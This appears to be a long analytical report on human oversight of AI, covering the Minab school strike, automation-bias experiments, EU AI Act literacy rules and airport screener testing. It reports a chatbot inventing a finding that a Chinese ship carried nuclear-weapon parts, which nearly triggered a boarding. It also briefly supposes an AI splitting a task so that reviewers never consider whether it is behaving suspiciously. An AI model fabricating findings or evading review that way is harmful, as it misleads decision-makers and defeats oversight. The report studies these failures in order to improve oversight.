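On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Later evidence points mainly to old data and to people who did not check it, though early commentators blamed AI because the United States was using the Maven Smart System to select targets.

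The US government has said almost nothing on the record about the cause. The White House and the Pentagon repeatedly answered that the investigation was continuing. Lawmakers said that the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have something to protect.

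In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the United States was responsible for the strike. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled it a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, used that outdated information to create the coordinates. Satellite images show that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016 and that someone had since painted a sports field on the asphalt. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the information.

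At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

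That analyst had the skill to spot the change and recorded it. A course might have taught the analyst to enter the note in a second system, but linking the two systems would have worked for every analyst, including those who forgot the second entry.

In July, three sources told CNN that commanders had also set aside warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software prompting users to reverify old intelligence. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

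If this is true, the software had alerted the commanders that the data were old and they had the authority to order a new check, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem at that stage. The alerts apparently concerned the age of the intelligence and did not reveal that the building was a school, so a commander may have seen many similar warnings and expected most of them to be harmless. Doctors dismiss drug alerts for the same reason, but a drug alert usually concerns one patient, while here a single decision could set aside the warnings for many targets.

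American targeting doctrine already required the missing check. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that officers must review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a database label. Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander share this responsibility with the DIA. But a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would have found nothing wrong with the target. Because the later reviewers were relying on the same label, adding more of them or training them better in the law would not have made the check much more independent.

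The Decoder reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If checking one target against recent images took an analyst an hour, 1,000 targets would take 125 eight-hour shifts. But the building was a fixed target and the United States had some control over when the war began, so analysts could have done much of this work in the preceding months if commanders had assigned enough of them to it.

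Sources still disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard the same from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who listed overreliance on AI among the contributing factors, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) reported that list under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes well beyond what the officials said.

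The two sets of officials may disagree less than they seem to. Relying too much on AI is a human error, and it could have led people to skip a check even if the software worked as intended. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in the old label and made it look more reliable than it was. That would have contributed to the failure, but no published evidence shows that it happened. The label was wrong long before anyone connected a language model to Maven.

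The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. An AI-literacy course would not have helped in Belgrade, and the similarity suggests it would have done little in Minab.

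Training in targeting itself is a more plausible part of the explanation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military lacked experienced specialists, and training those who remained could make up for only part of the loss. A former Pentagon official quoted by KTNV blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Shanahan also said that a command that failed to verify its intelligence had no excuse, which places responsibility on the command rather than the career system.

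Some targeting experts conclude that the military needs more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. The Pentagon later announced an initiative on AI agents, also a step toward more automation. An automatic comparison might well have flagged the school, which had been visible online for years. But the target-development software had reportedly already raised an alert about old data, and the commanders bypassed it.

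### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the United States came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a special operations analyst entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

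Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the material. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The analyst made a commission error, and it is not clear what training the analyst had. It was known in American intelligence that chatbots invent things. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend". An analyst could know this and still accept a plausible answer about an unfamiliar material. A specific routine would have helped, such as looking up the material in a technical reference or asking a weapons specialist before writing the report. Training can teach such a routine, but a rule that nobody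 may circulate a claim about nuclear weapons without a specialist's signature would also cover analysts who had not learned it.

The people who received the report had a different problem, because it looked like the work of a trained analyst. Commanders are used to trusting documents in that format, and the second use of AI gave this one the usual signs of quality without the analysis they normally indicate. A course on checking AI outputs would not have prompted them to check it, since they apparently did not know AI had produced it until shortly before the operation. They needed a label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, or a habit of asking how an analyst knows something, whatever the source.

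That habit is older than AI, and someone did eventually question the report, so the incident was a late success for human oversight as well as a failure. The public accounts do not explain what prompted the closer look. The system had a working safeguard if this was a standard step before any boarding, but if one official just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

The Pentagon was encouraging rapid adoption at the time. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called in January for the military to "unleash experimentation" and give AI tools to three million personnel. Experimenting is a good way to learn where a tool fails, if people find the failures before they circulate the results.

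### What an accident inquiry can establish

An inquiry can reconstruct a chain of events in far more detail than an experiment or an alert log can. Fogarty's investigators could compare what the sailors remembered with what the ship had recorded. Without that comparison, people might still believe that Flight 655 was descending. The British board could identify a specific gap in a specific training course. People who design training can use findings like these to decide what to include.

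Inquiries into targeting errors do not show how often reviewers fail. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 2003 over an area with about 60 Patriot units, so Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Two wrong shootdowns among, say, two million observations would be a rate of one in a million. Investigators study the two shootdowns and usually learn nothing about the crews that correctly held fire, or about any false classification that a well-trained crew caught.

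As with the FDA's reports on medical devices, this makes it hard to tell whether training contributed. The Patriot crews that never fired at a friendly aircraft may have gone through the same rote drills.

Investigators also have to imagine what a better-trained crew would have done, and they do so knowing that the aircraft was an airliner. In hindsight its rising altitude looks like an obvious clue, but the crew saw it among many other signals, most of which pointed towards an attack. Investigators therefore tend to overestimate what training could have achieved.

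Simulation could partly replace imagining what better-trained crews would have done. The Army could take the recorded data from an accident, change the details so that nobody recognised it, and put 40 crews through it, half with ordinary training and half with practice on false alarms. If 12 of the 20 ordinary crews fired and 6 of the 20 specially trained crews did, the training share for that scenario would be 50 percent. The trial would also need scenarios in which the simulated threat was a real missile, to find out whether the specially trained crews had become slower to defend themselves. The result would still be limited to one unusual day, simulated without any risk to life.

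The sample of accidents is also skewed, because inquiries follow when people die or a war nearly starts, and when the victims are visible. The Tornado's crew belonged to an allied air force that could hold its own inquiry. A man killed after Lavender wrongly marked him has no such institution to investigate his death, which may be recorded as a successful strike.

### Who gains from the explanation

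The organisation that investigates an accident is often one of its possible causes. Blaming the operator is convenient for a military that wants to keep using the weapon, because the remedy is a reprimand or a course rather than a new radar. Blaming a lack of training is gentler on the operator but also leaves the equipment unchanged. Detroit's police chief likewise blamed the operators after the false facial recognition match.

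Blaming the machine can be just as convenient. If AI had put the school on the target list, the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings would look less responsible, and critics of military AI would have a powerful example. Officials who have staked their careers on AI have reason to prefer blaming old databases, because that supports the case for more software. None of these motives makes an explanation false, and the old database may well be the best explanation of Minab. But they are a good reason to give more weight to findings that hurt the people who made them, such as the British board's conclusion that the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed.

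Institutions sometimes prefer to leave an error unexplained. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted the interviews from the Minab investigation to a handful of officers, even though commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used them to avoid another mistake. The sources also said that nobody had ordered the DIA's usual detailed review of the strike, but a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The sources pointed out that a similar DIA review a year earlier had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and that the agency's director had later lost his job.

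## Experiments on causes of failure other than training

Experiments can test whether a clearer screen or simpler controls would reduce errors, whereas an inquiry cannot rerun an accident with those changes. If researchers change one thing other than training and people make fewer errors, lack of training was not the only cause of those errors. Some changes make a large difference, while others do nothing. In Skitka's flight simulation, neither a second crew member nor a "Verify" prompt helped.

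### The effort of correcting an error

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

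The people who had to enter the right figure objected less often. They missed more of the supposed AI's errors but rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68 percent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference was no longer significant after statistical adjustment. The extra work therefore seems mainly to have raised people's threshold for objecting.

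Surprisingly, accuracy did not fall, even though four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. Perhaps some people who had to enter a better figure looked for one and realised there wasn't one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. That would remove the reason to let errors stand, but based on their results, it might also produce more wrong objections.

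Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half of the participants could earn 75 pence on top of their £1.95 pay by being among the most accurate tenth. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best.

The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82 percent of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of those that broke the tutorial's definitions, although the definitions also appeared on every screen. A better tutorial could help people catch these errors, and if it raised the catch rate to 77 percent, it would prevent two-thirds of the misses.

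Some of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism improves accuracy when most of the suggestions are wrong, but it might not when the AI is right more often. Nobody was assigned to be sceptical, so the experiment doesn't show whether training people to be sceptical would have the same effect.

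### When the alerts are wrong

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, varied the quality of prescribing software. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictitious patients. Each patient's list included one medicine unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the software correctly warned about it. For another three, the alerts were off and the students knew it. For the remaining three, the software gave no warning about the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one.

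The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Unsafe medicine prescribed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The same students, with the same training and instructions, missed 8 percent or 78 percent of the unsafe medicines, depending on the alerts. The formula for the training share also works for other causes. Students missed 77.8 percent of the unsafe medicines with wrong alerts and 49.1 percent with no alerts, so wrong alerts account for (77.8 − 49.1) / 77.8, or 37 percent, of the misses. By the same formula, wrong alerts account for 88 percent of the withheld medicines.

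The students would probably have overlooked the other 63 percent of the missed dangers even without any software, so gaps in ordinary medical training could explain many of them. Most of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, and just seven had any previous training in electronic prescribing.

Switching off all alerts would be a poor remedy because correct alerts prevented so many errors. On these figures, software that warned of more than about 41 percent of the dangers would reduce the number missed. That calculation ignores the harm from false alerts and assumes that students would respond to alerts the same way however often they were right.

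Lyell and colleagues also lengthened some of the lists from three medicines to eight and interrupted students with a dose calculation. Neither change significantly affected how often wrong alerts misled them. This is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter. Students missed about as many dangers in the long lists as in the short ones even with the alerts off, so the long lists may not have been much harder. After an interruption, students could still see the half-finished order on the screen, which made it easier to pick up where they had left off than it would be on a hospital ward.

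*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. It found automation bias even in people doing a single task, although many researchers had thought the bias arose only when people did several things at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis, and checking the aid was mentally demanding. Easier checking could help explain why wrong explanations did so little damage among the Snapchat moderators, who could check a short post by reading it. But few of the 40 studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than without it, so the link between automation bias and the difficulty of checking is tentative.

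### Looking at the right page and missing the answer

The prescribing software recorded which reference pages the students opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these records, excluding cases with interruptions. When students saw a false alert, they opened the medicine's reference page in only 111 of 227 cases, even though the alert gave direct access to it.

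They withheld the safe medicine 82.8 percent of the time when they did not open the page, and 45.9 percent of the time when they did, even though the page contradicted the alert. Manzey and colleagues had found the same "looking-but-not-seeing" in their simulated spacecraft.

One explanation is that people who already trust an alert give little attention to what they read. Students who followed a false alert had spent an average of 23.6 percent of their time in the drug reference, compared with 29.7 percent for those who resisted it. A separate analysis found that students who missed an unsafe medicine had put less mental effort into the task, but found no such difference for false alerts.

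Trust in the software cannot be the whole explanation. With the alerts off, students who opened the page for the unsafe medicine still prescribed it 35.4 percent of the time. With wrong alerts, the figure was 45.9 percent, which coincidentally matches the figure for false alerts, but it comes from only 37 cases, so the difference from 35.4 percent could easily be due to chance. A student who reads the right page, has no alert to defer to and still prescribes the medicine probably has trouble applying the page to the patient, and clinical teaching could help with that.

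Students also opened the page for the unsafe medicine less often when the software was on but failed to warn them, in 15.4 percent of cases compared with 47.1 percent with the alerts off. Better clinical teaching would not help a student who never opened the page, unless the student already knew about the danger.

### Showing physicians which answers to doubt

People who follow bad advice often know that the aid makes mistakes. After their simulated flights, the students in Skitka's experiment estimated that the aid had given correct instructions about 82 percent of the time; the true figure was 94 percent. They all remembered that the gauges were accurate. Yet they had followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them had followed all six. Some may have become suspicious of the aid only towards the end, but overconfidence in it does not obviously explain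 their errors.

The Lahore researchers tried giving physicians more specific information. All 72 participants in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* were already trained in AI. To enter the trial, they needed at least ten hours of instruction on language models, with hands-on practice. The physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

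Half of the physicians also saw two accuracy cues. The first was ChatGPT's score on a standard test, meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. In the earlier Lahore trial, wrong advice in three of six cases had lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points after adjustment. If the errors were equally damaging in both trials, the cues offset about half of that loss (from a tenth to nearly all of it, given the margin of error). This comparison is rough because the trials used different cases and different versions of ChatGPT.

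The gain shows that a change to the screen could improve performance beyond what training had achieved, but not that the physicians had forgotten their training. The ratings suggested which recommendations were wrong, whereas a course could have taught the physicians in advance only that some would be. Skitka's "Verify" prompt may have failed because it appeared next to every instruction, right or wrong.

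If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, their ratings will put a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, and a physician may check it less carefully than with no light. The 7.6 points are an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so they don't show how often this happened.

### Deciding first and splitting up the task

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has reached a decision. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

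Deciding first does not eliminate the problem. The 46 physicians who gave a diagnosis before seeing a language model's answer still abandoned a correct diagnosis about a third of the time when the model was wrong. They might have done worse if they had seen the model's answer from the start, but the study had no such group. A radiologist who decides first also loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because they have to read every scan unaided before seeing the AI's marks.

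Xu and colleagues tested two other ways of presenting an AI's work. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions from nine sources, some about long texts and some about whether someone was being deceptive. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4 percent without help to 38.3 percent with this help.

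The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and a non-significant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this gap as over-reliance, but it is only partly convincing evidence, because a correct answer on the screen will naturally help more than a wrong one, and people did no worse with the model's wrong answers than without help. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, which is better evidence of over-reliance.

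In the other method, the model divided each question into nearly nine parts on average. People answered the parts the model was unsure about, and the model combined everything into a final answer. This method did not produce the same gap between questions the model had got right and wrong. But the paper contradicts itself on whether participants saw the model's proposed answers to the parts, so it is unclear whether the gap disappeared because the questions were split up or because the answers were hidden.

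Splitting improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but reduced it by 41.7 points on a set of very hard science questions. These figures are unreliable because the test had only 122 questions, drawn from eight of the nine sources. Splitting did not help with detecting deception. If an AI gave gardening advice in a conversation, the model might divide that conversation into questions about gardening, so that nobody had to consider whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Training people to spot deception would help little if they then had only gardening questions to answer.

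### Making people accountable

Reviewers might also check more if they expect to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students.

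The researchers noticed the pattern among pilots only afterwards. It may not mean that feeling accountable makes people careful, because a conscientious pilot would probably feel accountable and check the instruments without being told to do either.

Imposed accountability has helped in some experiments. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who had been made accountable. Imposing accountability may add little for professional pilots if they already feel responsible for the aircraft, while students have less reason to care unless someone holds them accountable.

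In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared accountability with a simple form of teaching. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest read only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this may be because careful people do both.

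### Comparing the effects with those of training

The prescribing experiment allows the most direct comparison, because the same formula applies. Wrong alerts accounted for 88 percent of the withheld medicines and 37 percent of the missed dangers. The training share was 78 percent for the false diagnosis in Berlin and 33 percent for Skitka's lesson on automation bias. A hospital could copy the procedure that produced Berlin's 78 percent, but it cannot switch off only the wrong alerts, because it doesn't know which ones they are. The 88 and 37 percent are therefore closer to a limit on what better software could achieve than to the effect of any available product.

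Few experiments have tested training and a redesign on the same people doing the same task. Skitka's did, and the lesson worked better than the "Verify" prompt, but adding one word to a screen is a very modest redesign. A fairer experiment would compare the lesson with something like the physicians' case-by-case ratings.

### When a redesign needs training

Training and design can achieve more together than their separate effects would suggest. For example, in the prescribing records, students followed 64.8 percent of the false alerts in the cases without interruptions. If new software displayed the reference page automatically, and everyone then did as well as the students who had chosen to open it, the rate would fall to 45.9 percent, eliminating 29 percent of the errors. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the students who chose to open the page may have been more careful than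 the rest.

Suppose the hospital kept the old software and ran a course on using drug references. The course halves the errors of students who open the page but doesn't persuade anyone else to open it. The error rate falls to about 53.5 percent, which removes 17 percent of the errors. With both the new software and the course, the rate falls to 23 percent, which removes 65 percent of the errors. That is much more than the 29 percent removed by the software alone plus the 17 percent removed by the course alone, because everyone now sees the page and knows how to use it.

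People also need to understand the redesign. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations of an AI's output can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple. The risk is greatest for less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A physician who sees a green light needs to know that it means three other models rated the answer highly, and that all three could be wrong. A physician who thinks it means the answer has been verified may be worse off than with no light.

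The physicians who benefited from the ratings all knew something about language models, so the trial can't show whether the ratings would help physicians who don't. A trial with four groups could test this by giving the ratings to half of the trained physicians and half of the untrained ones. If only the trained physicians improved, a hospital that bought the ratings would also have to pay for the course.

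## Training requirements and certificates for people who oversee AI

The law requires some employers to train their reviewers, whether or not the training reduces errors. But none of the main rules for hospitals, online platforms or armed forces requires reviewers to show that they can catch an AI system's mistakes. Airports and nuclear regulators do test their people with simulated threats and failures, and their experience gives some idea of what a competence test for AI reviewers could achieve.

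### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. From February 2025, Article 4 required both groups to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, whatever kind of AI system they developed or used. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

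The lawmakers said that strict duties did not suit every organisation and were a burden, especially for small companies. They cited no evidence on whether the old duty had reduced errors, so the change is not evidence about whether training works.

The European Commission's guidance was modest even before the change. Its *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, advised that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. It also said "There is no need for a certificate", a line that Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes, and accepted an internal record of training instead. According to 9am, which quotes the updated guidance, national authorities were to start enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026 and could impose penalties. They will probably find it easier to penalise a company that did nothing than one whose course didn't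 work.

Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and many in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly binds providers, who must supply the system in a way that enables reviewers to understand its limits and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak requirement, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that the aid could fail and still followed many of its wrong instructions.

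The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate confirmation is better than a countersignature, provided the two people don't rely on the same faulty record.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). This is the best wording in the Act, because it treats competence as separate from training and recognises that a competent reviewer also needs authority and support. It doesn't explain how an employer should establish that someone is competent, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that in practice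 firms tend to point to an organisational chart.

Neither article applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that buys a scan reader in 2027 could therefore use it for years without ever having to comply with Article 26.

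The amendments also let the Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU product law already gives equivalent protection. They do not let it limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital might have to appoint competent reviewers for a device whose maker no longer has to meet Article 14 in full. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on both articles, and these would be a good place to define competence.

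### Rules for moderators and soldiers

Content moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so in general only Article 4 covers moderators' training. Under the Digital Services Act, when a user challenges a moderation decision, the platform must have "appropriately qualified staff" supervise the answer and may not leave it entirely to software. The law does not define "appropriately qualified". Platforms must also describe their moderators' training in their transparency reports.

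The AI Act does not cover targeting officers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act still excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and the relevant doctrine. This certifies attendance more than skill, because the directive doesn't set a number of false targets that an operator must recognise. The directive applies to weapons, so software that only proposes targets, as Maven does, may fall outside it.

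The Political Declaration's Provision G covers all military AI, not only weapons. It calls on states to train people so that they "sufficiently understand" the systems, but includes no way to check whether they do. Kahn and colleagues also quote a draft text from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons, which calls on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. Detecting automation bias would require some kind of test, so this draft comes closer than the declaration to calling for one.

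| Rule | Who has to act | Training | Competence | Test of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Must support AI literacy | No set level | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Must enable reviewers to understand the system | Only for remote identification | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Required | Required | None |
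| Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Must describe it in reports | "Appropriately qualified" staff for complaints | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Armed services | Required | Must certify that operators are trained | None |
| Political Declaration | States that endorsed it | Recommended | Should "sufficiently understand" | None |

### How many reviewers have had training

To work out how many of its present failures a course could prevent, a hospital has to know how many of its reviewers are still untrained. If p is the untrained proportion of the workforce, u the miss rate of untrained reviewers and t the miss rate of trained ones, and everyone handles similar numbers of cases, then

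workforce training share = p(u − t) / [pu + (1 − p)t]

There seems to be no representative survey of how many clinicians, moderators or military staff have learned to oversee AI. The nearest figure is for workers in general. Scilife's *AI literacy in life sciences* cites a survey by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, in which only 15 percent of respondents in eleven member states had done anything in the previous year to build their AI skills. If 15 percent of reviewers were also trained, and training lowered the miss rate from 60 to 40 percent, the workforce training share would be 30 percent. But the survey counted any AI education, so someone who had taken a lesson in writing prompts would count as trained.

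Figures for particular professions are worse. Nearly all the physicians in the study of a 1.5-hour online course had no previous AI training. That may overstate the lack of training among physicians generally, because people who already know a subject are less likely to sign up for a short course on it, and only a fifth of the eligible physicians finished.

Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets to take part in their study, offering bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course grade, and 236 (44.6 percent) responded. West Point teaches AI to all its cadets, so nearly everyone in the sample had some AI training. The sample doesn't show how many serving targeting officers have had any.

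Facebook trains new moderators on its own rules, so nearly all of them have had that training, but nearly all could still lack training in how classifiers fail. Surveying moderators only on whether they had "been trained" would miss this difference.

A low response rate can leave the result very uncertain. Suppose a hospital surveys 1,000 reviewers, 450 reply, and half of those say they have taken an AI course. If none of the other 550 have taken one, 77.5 percent of the workforce is untrained, and with the same miss rates as before, the training share is 28 percent. If all 550 have taken one, only 22.5 percent is untrained, and the training share is 10 percent. The hospital could get the actual number from its own training records instead of sending a questionnaire.

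### What the certificates examine

Several organisations now offer certificates or badges in AI, most of which test knowledge. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate in AI governance, with a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, the relevant laws and how to manage risks. ISACA, an association of auditors and other technology specialists, offers one in auditing AI. These certificates suit people who write policies or inspect systems. Neither exam tests whether a radiologist, for example, can recognise when an AI has marked a scan wrongly.

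Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes a British government programme to train 10 million workers by 2030 through partnerships with companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. The programme's website offers short courses developed by industry, and people who complete one get a government-backed digital badge meant to show employers that they are competent. The programme sensibly checks the courses against a national benchmark, but a course can cover all the right topics without making anyone better at catching errors.

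No published study seems to have checked whether people with any of these certificates catch more AI errors at work than people without them. Interface, a European think tank, recommends against introducing an AI literacy certificate until there is a validated way to measure AI literacy, because a premature one could become a "box-ticking exercise" and encourage untested courses. For people who oversee high-risk systems, it instead proposes a documented assessment of competence, reviewed at least once a year or whenever the system changes. This is better than a general certificate, but employers would still need to know what to assess.

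The most detailed answer so far comes from Peh and colleagues, whose employer, the Straits Institute for Applied AI, is developing a commercial test called the SIAA Standard. Candidates do samples of real work with an AI assistant. The test covers six skills, including producing reliable work and keeping control of an AI that acts on its own. The evidence comes from simulated candidates, and the researchers acknowledge they still need to compare test results with performance in real jobs.

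### Airport screeners and seeded threats

For decades, airports have tested baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses the picture, the software reveals it. Airports can therefore measure how many of these threats each screener catches during ordinary work, and screeners get feedback that most AI reviewers never receive.

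Training does seem to help. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007), in *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners*, found that screeners detected more of these inserted threats after computer-based training, and that the improvement extended to objects that were not in the course. This is stronger evidence than a classroom test because the software measured the screeners on the job.

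The skill may not transfer to cases that training didn't cover, though. In *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) had people practise finding knives in X-ray images of bags over five sessions. They became better at recognising the knives but no better at scanning the bags, and they did worse when unfamiliar knives appeared. Similarly, the students in Berlin learned to doubt their aid's silence but not its diagnoses.

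Rare threats are a bigger difficulty. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in artificial baggage images. The same people missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, so the difference came from rarity, not skill. Most AI reviewers also look for rare problems, but most experiments on them make the problems far more common.

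Professional training does not remove this effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 American screeners who had just finished their course. They too missed more threats when threats were rare. After a session with threats in half of the bags and feedback on every answer, they did better when threats became rare again. Part of the gain came from a lower threshold for flagging a bag. A hospital could try the same thing by starting a shift with ten minutes of frequent, known AI errors, though nobody knows how long the benefit would last there.

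Screeners who do well on inserted images may still do poorly against a determined opponent. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered searches of passengers, so they don't measure X-ray reading alone. But they suggest that inserted images are easier to catch than deliberately hidden objects.

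Screening, like AI oversight, is repetitive, hurried and usually uneventful. But people in these studies looked for the threat themselves, while an AI reviewer often sees a recommendation first and has to find why it is wrong.

### Courses in comparing faces

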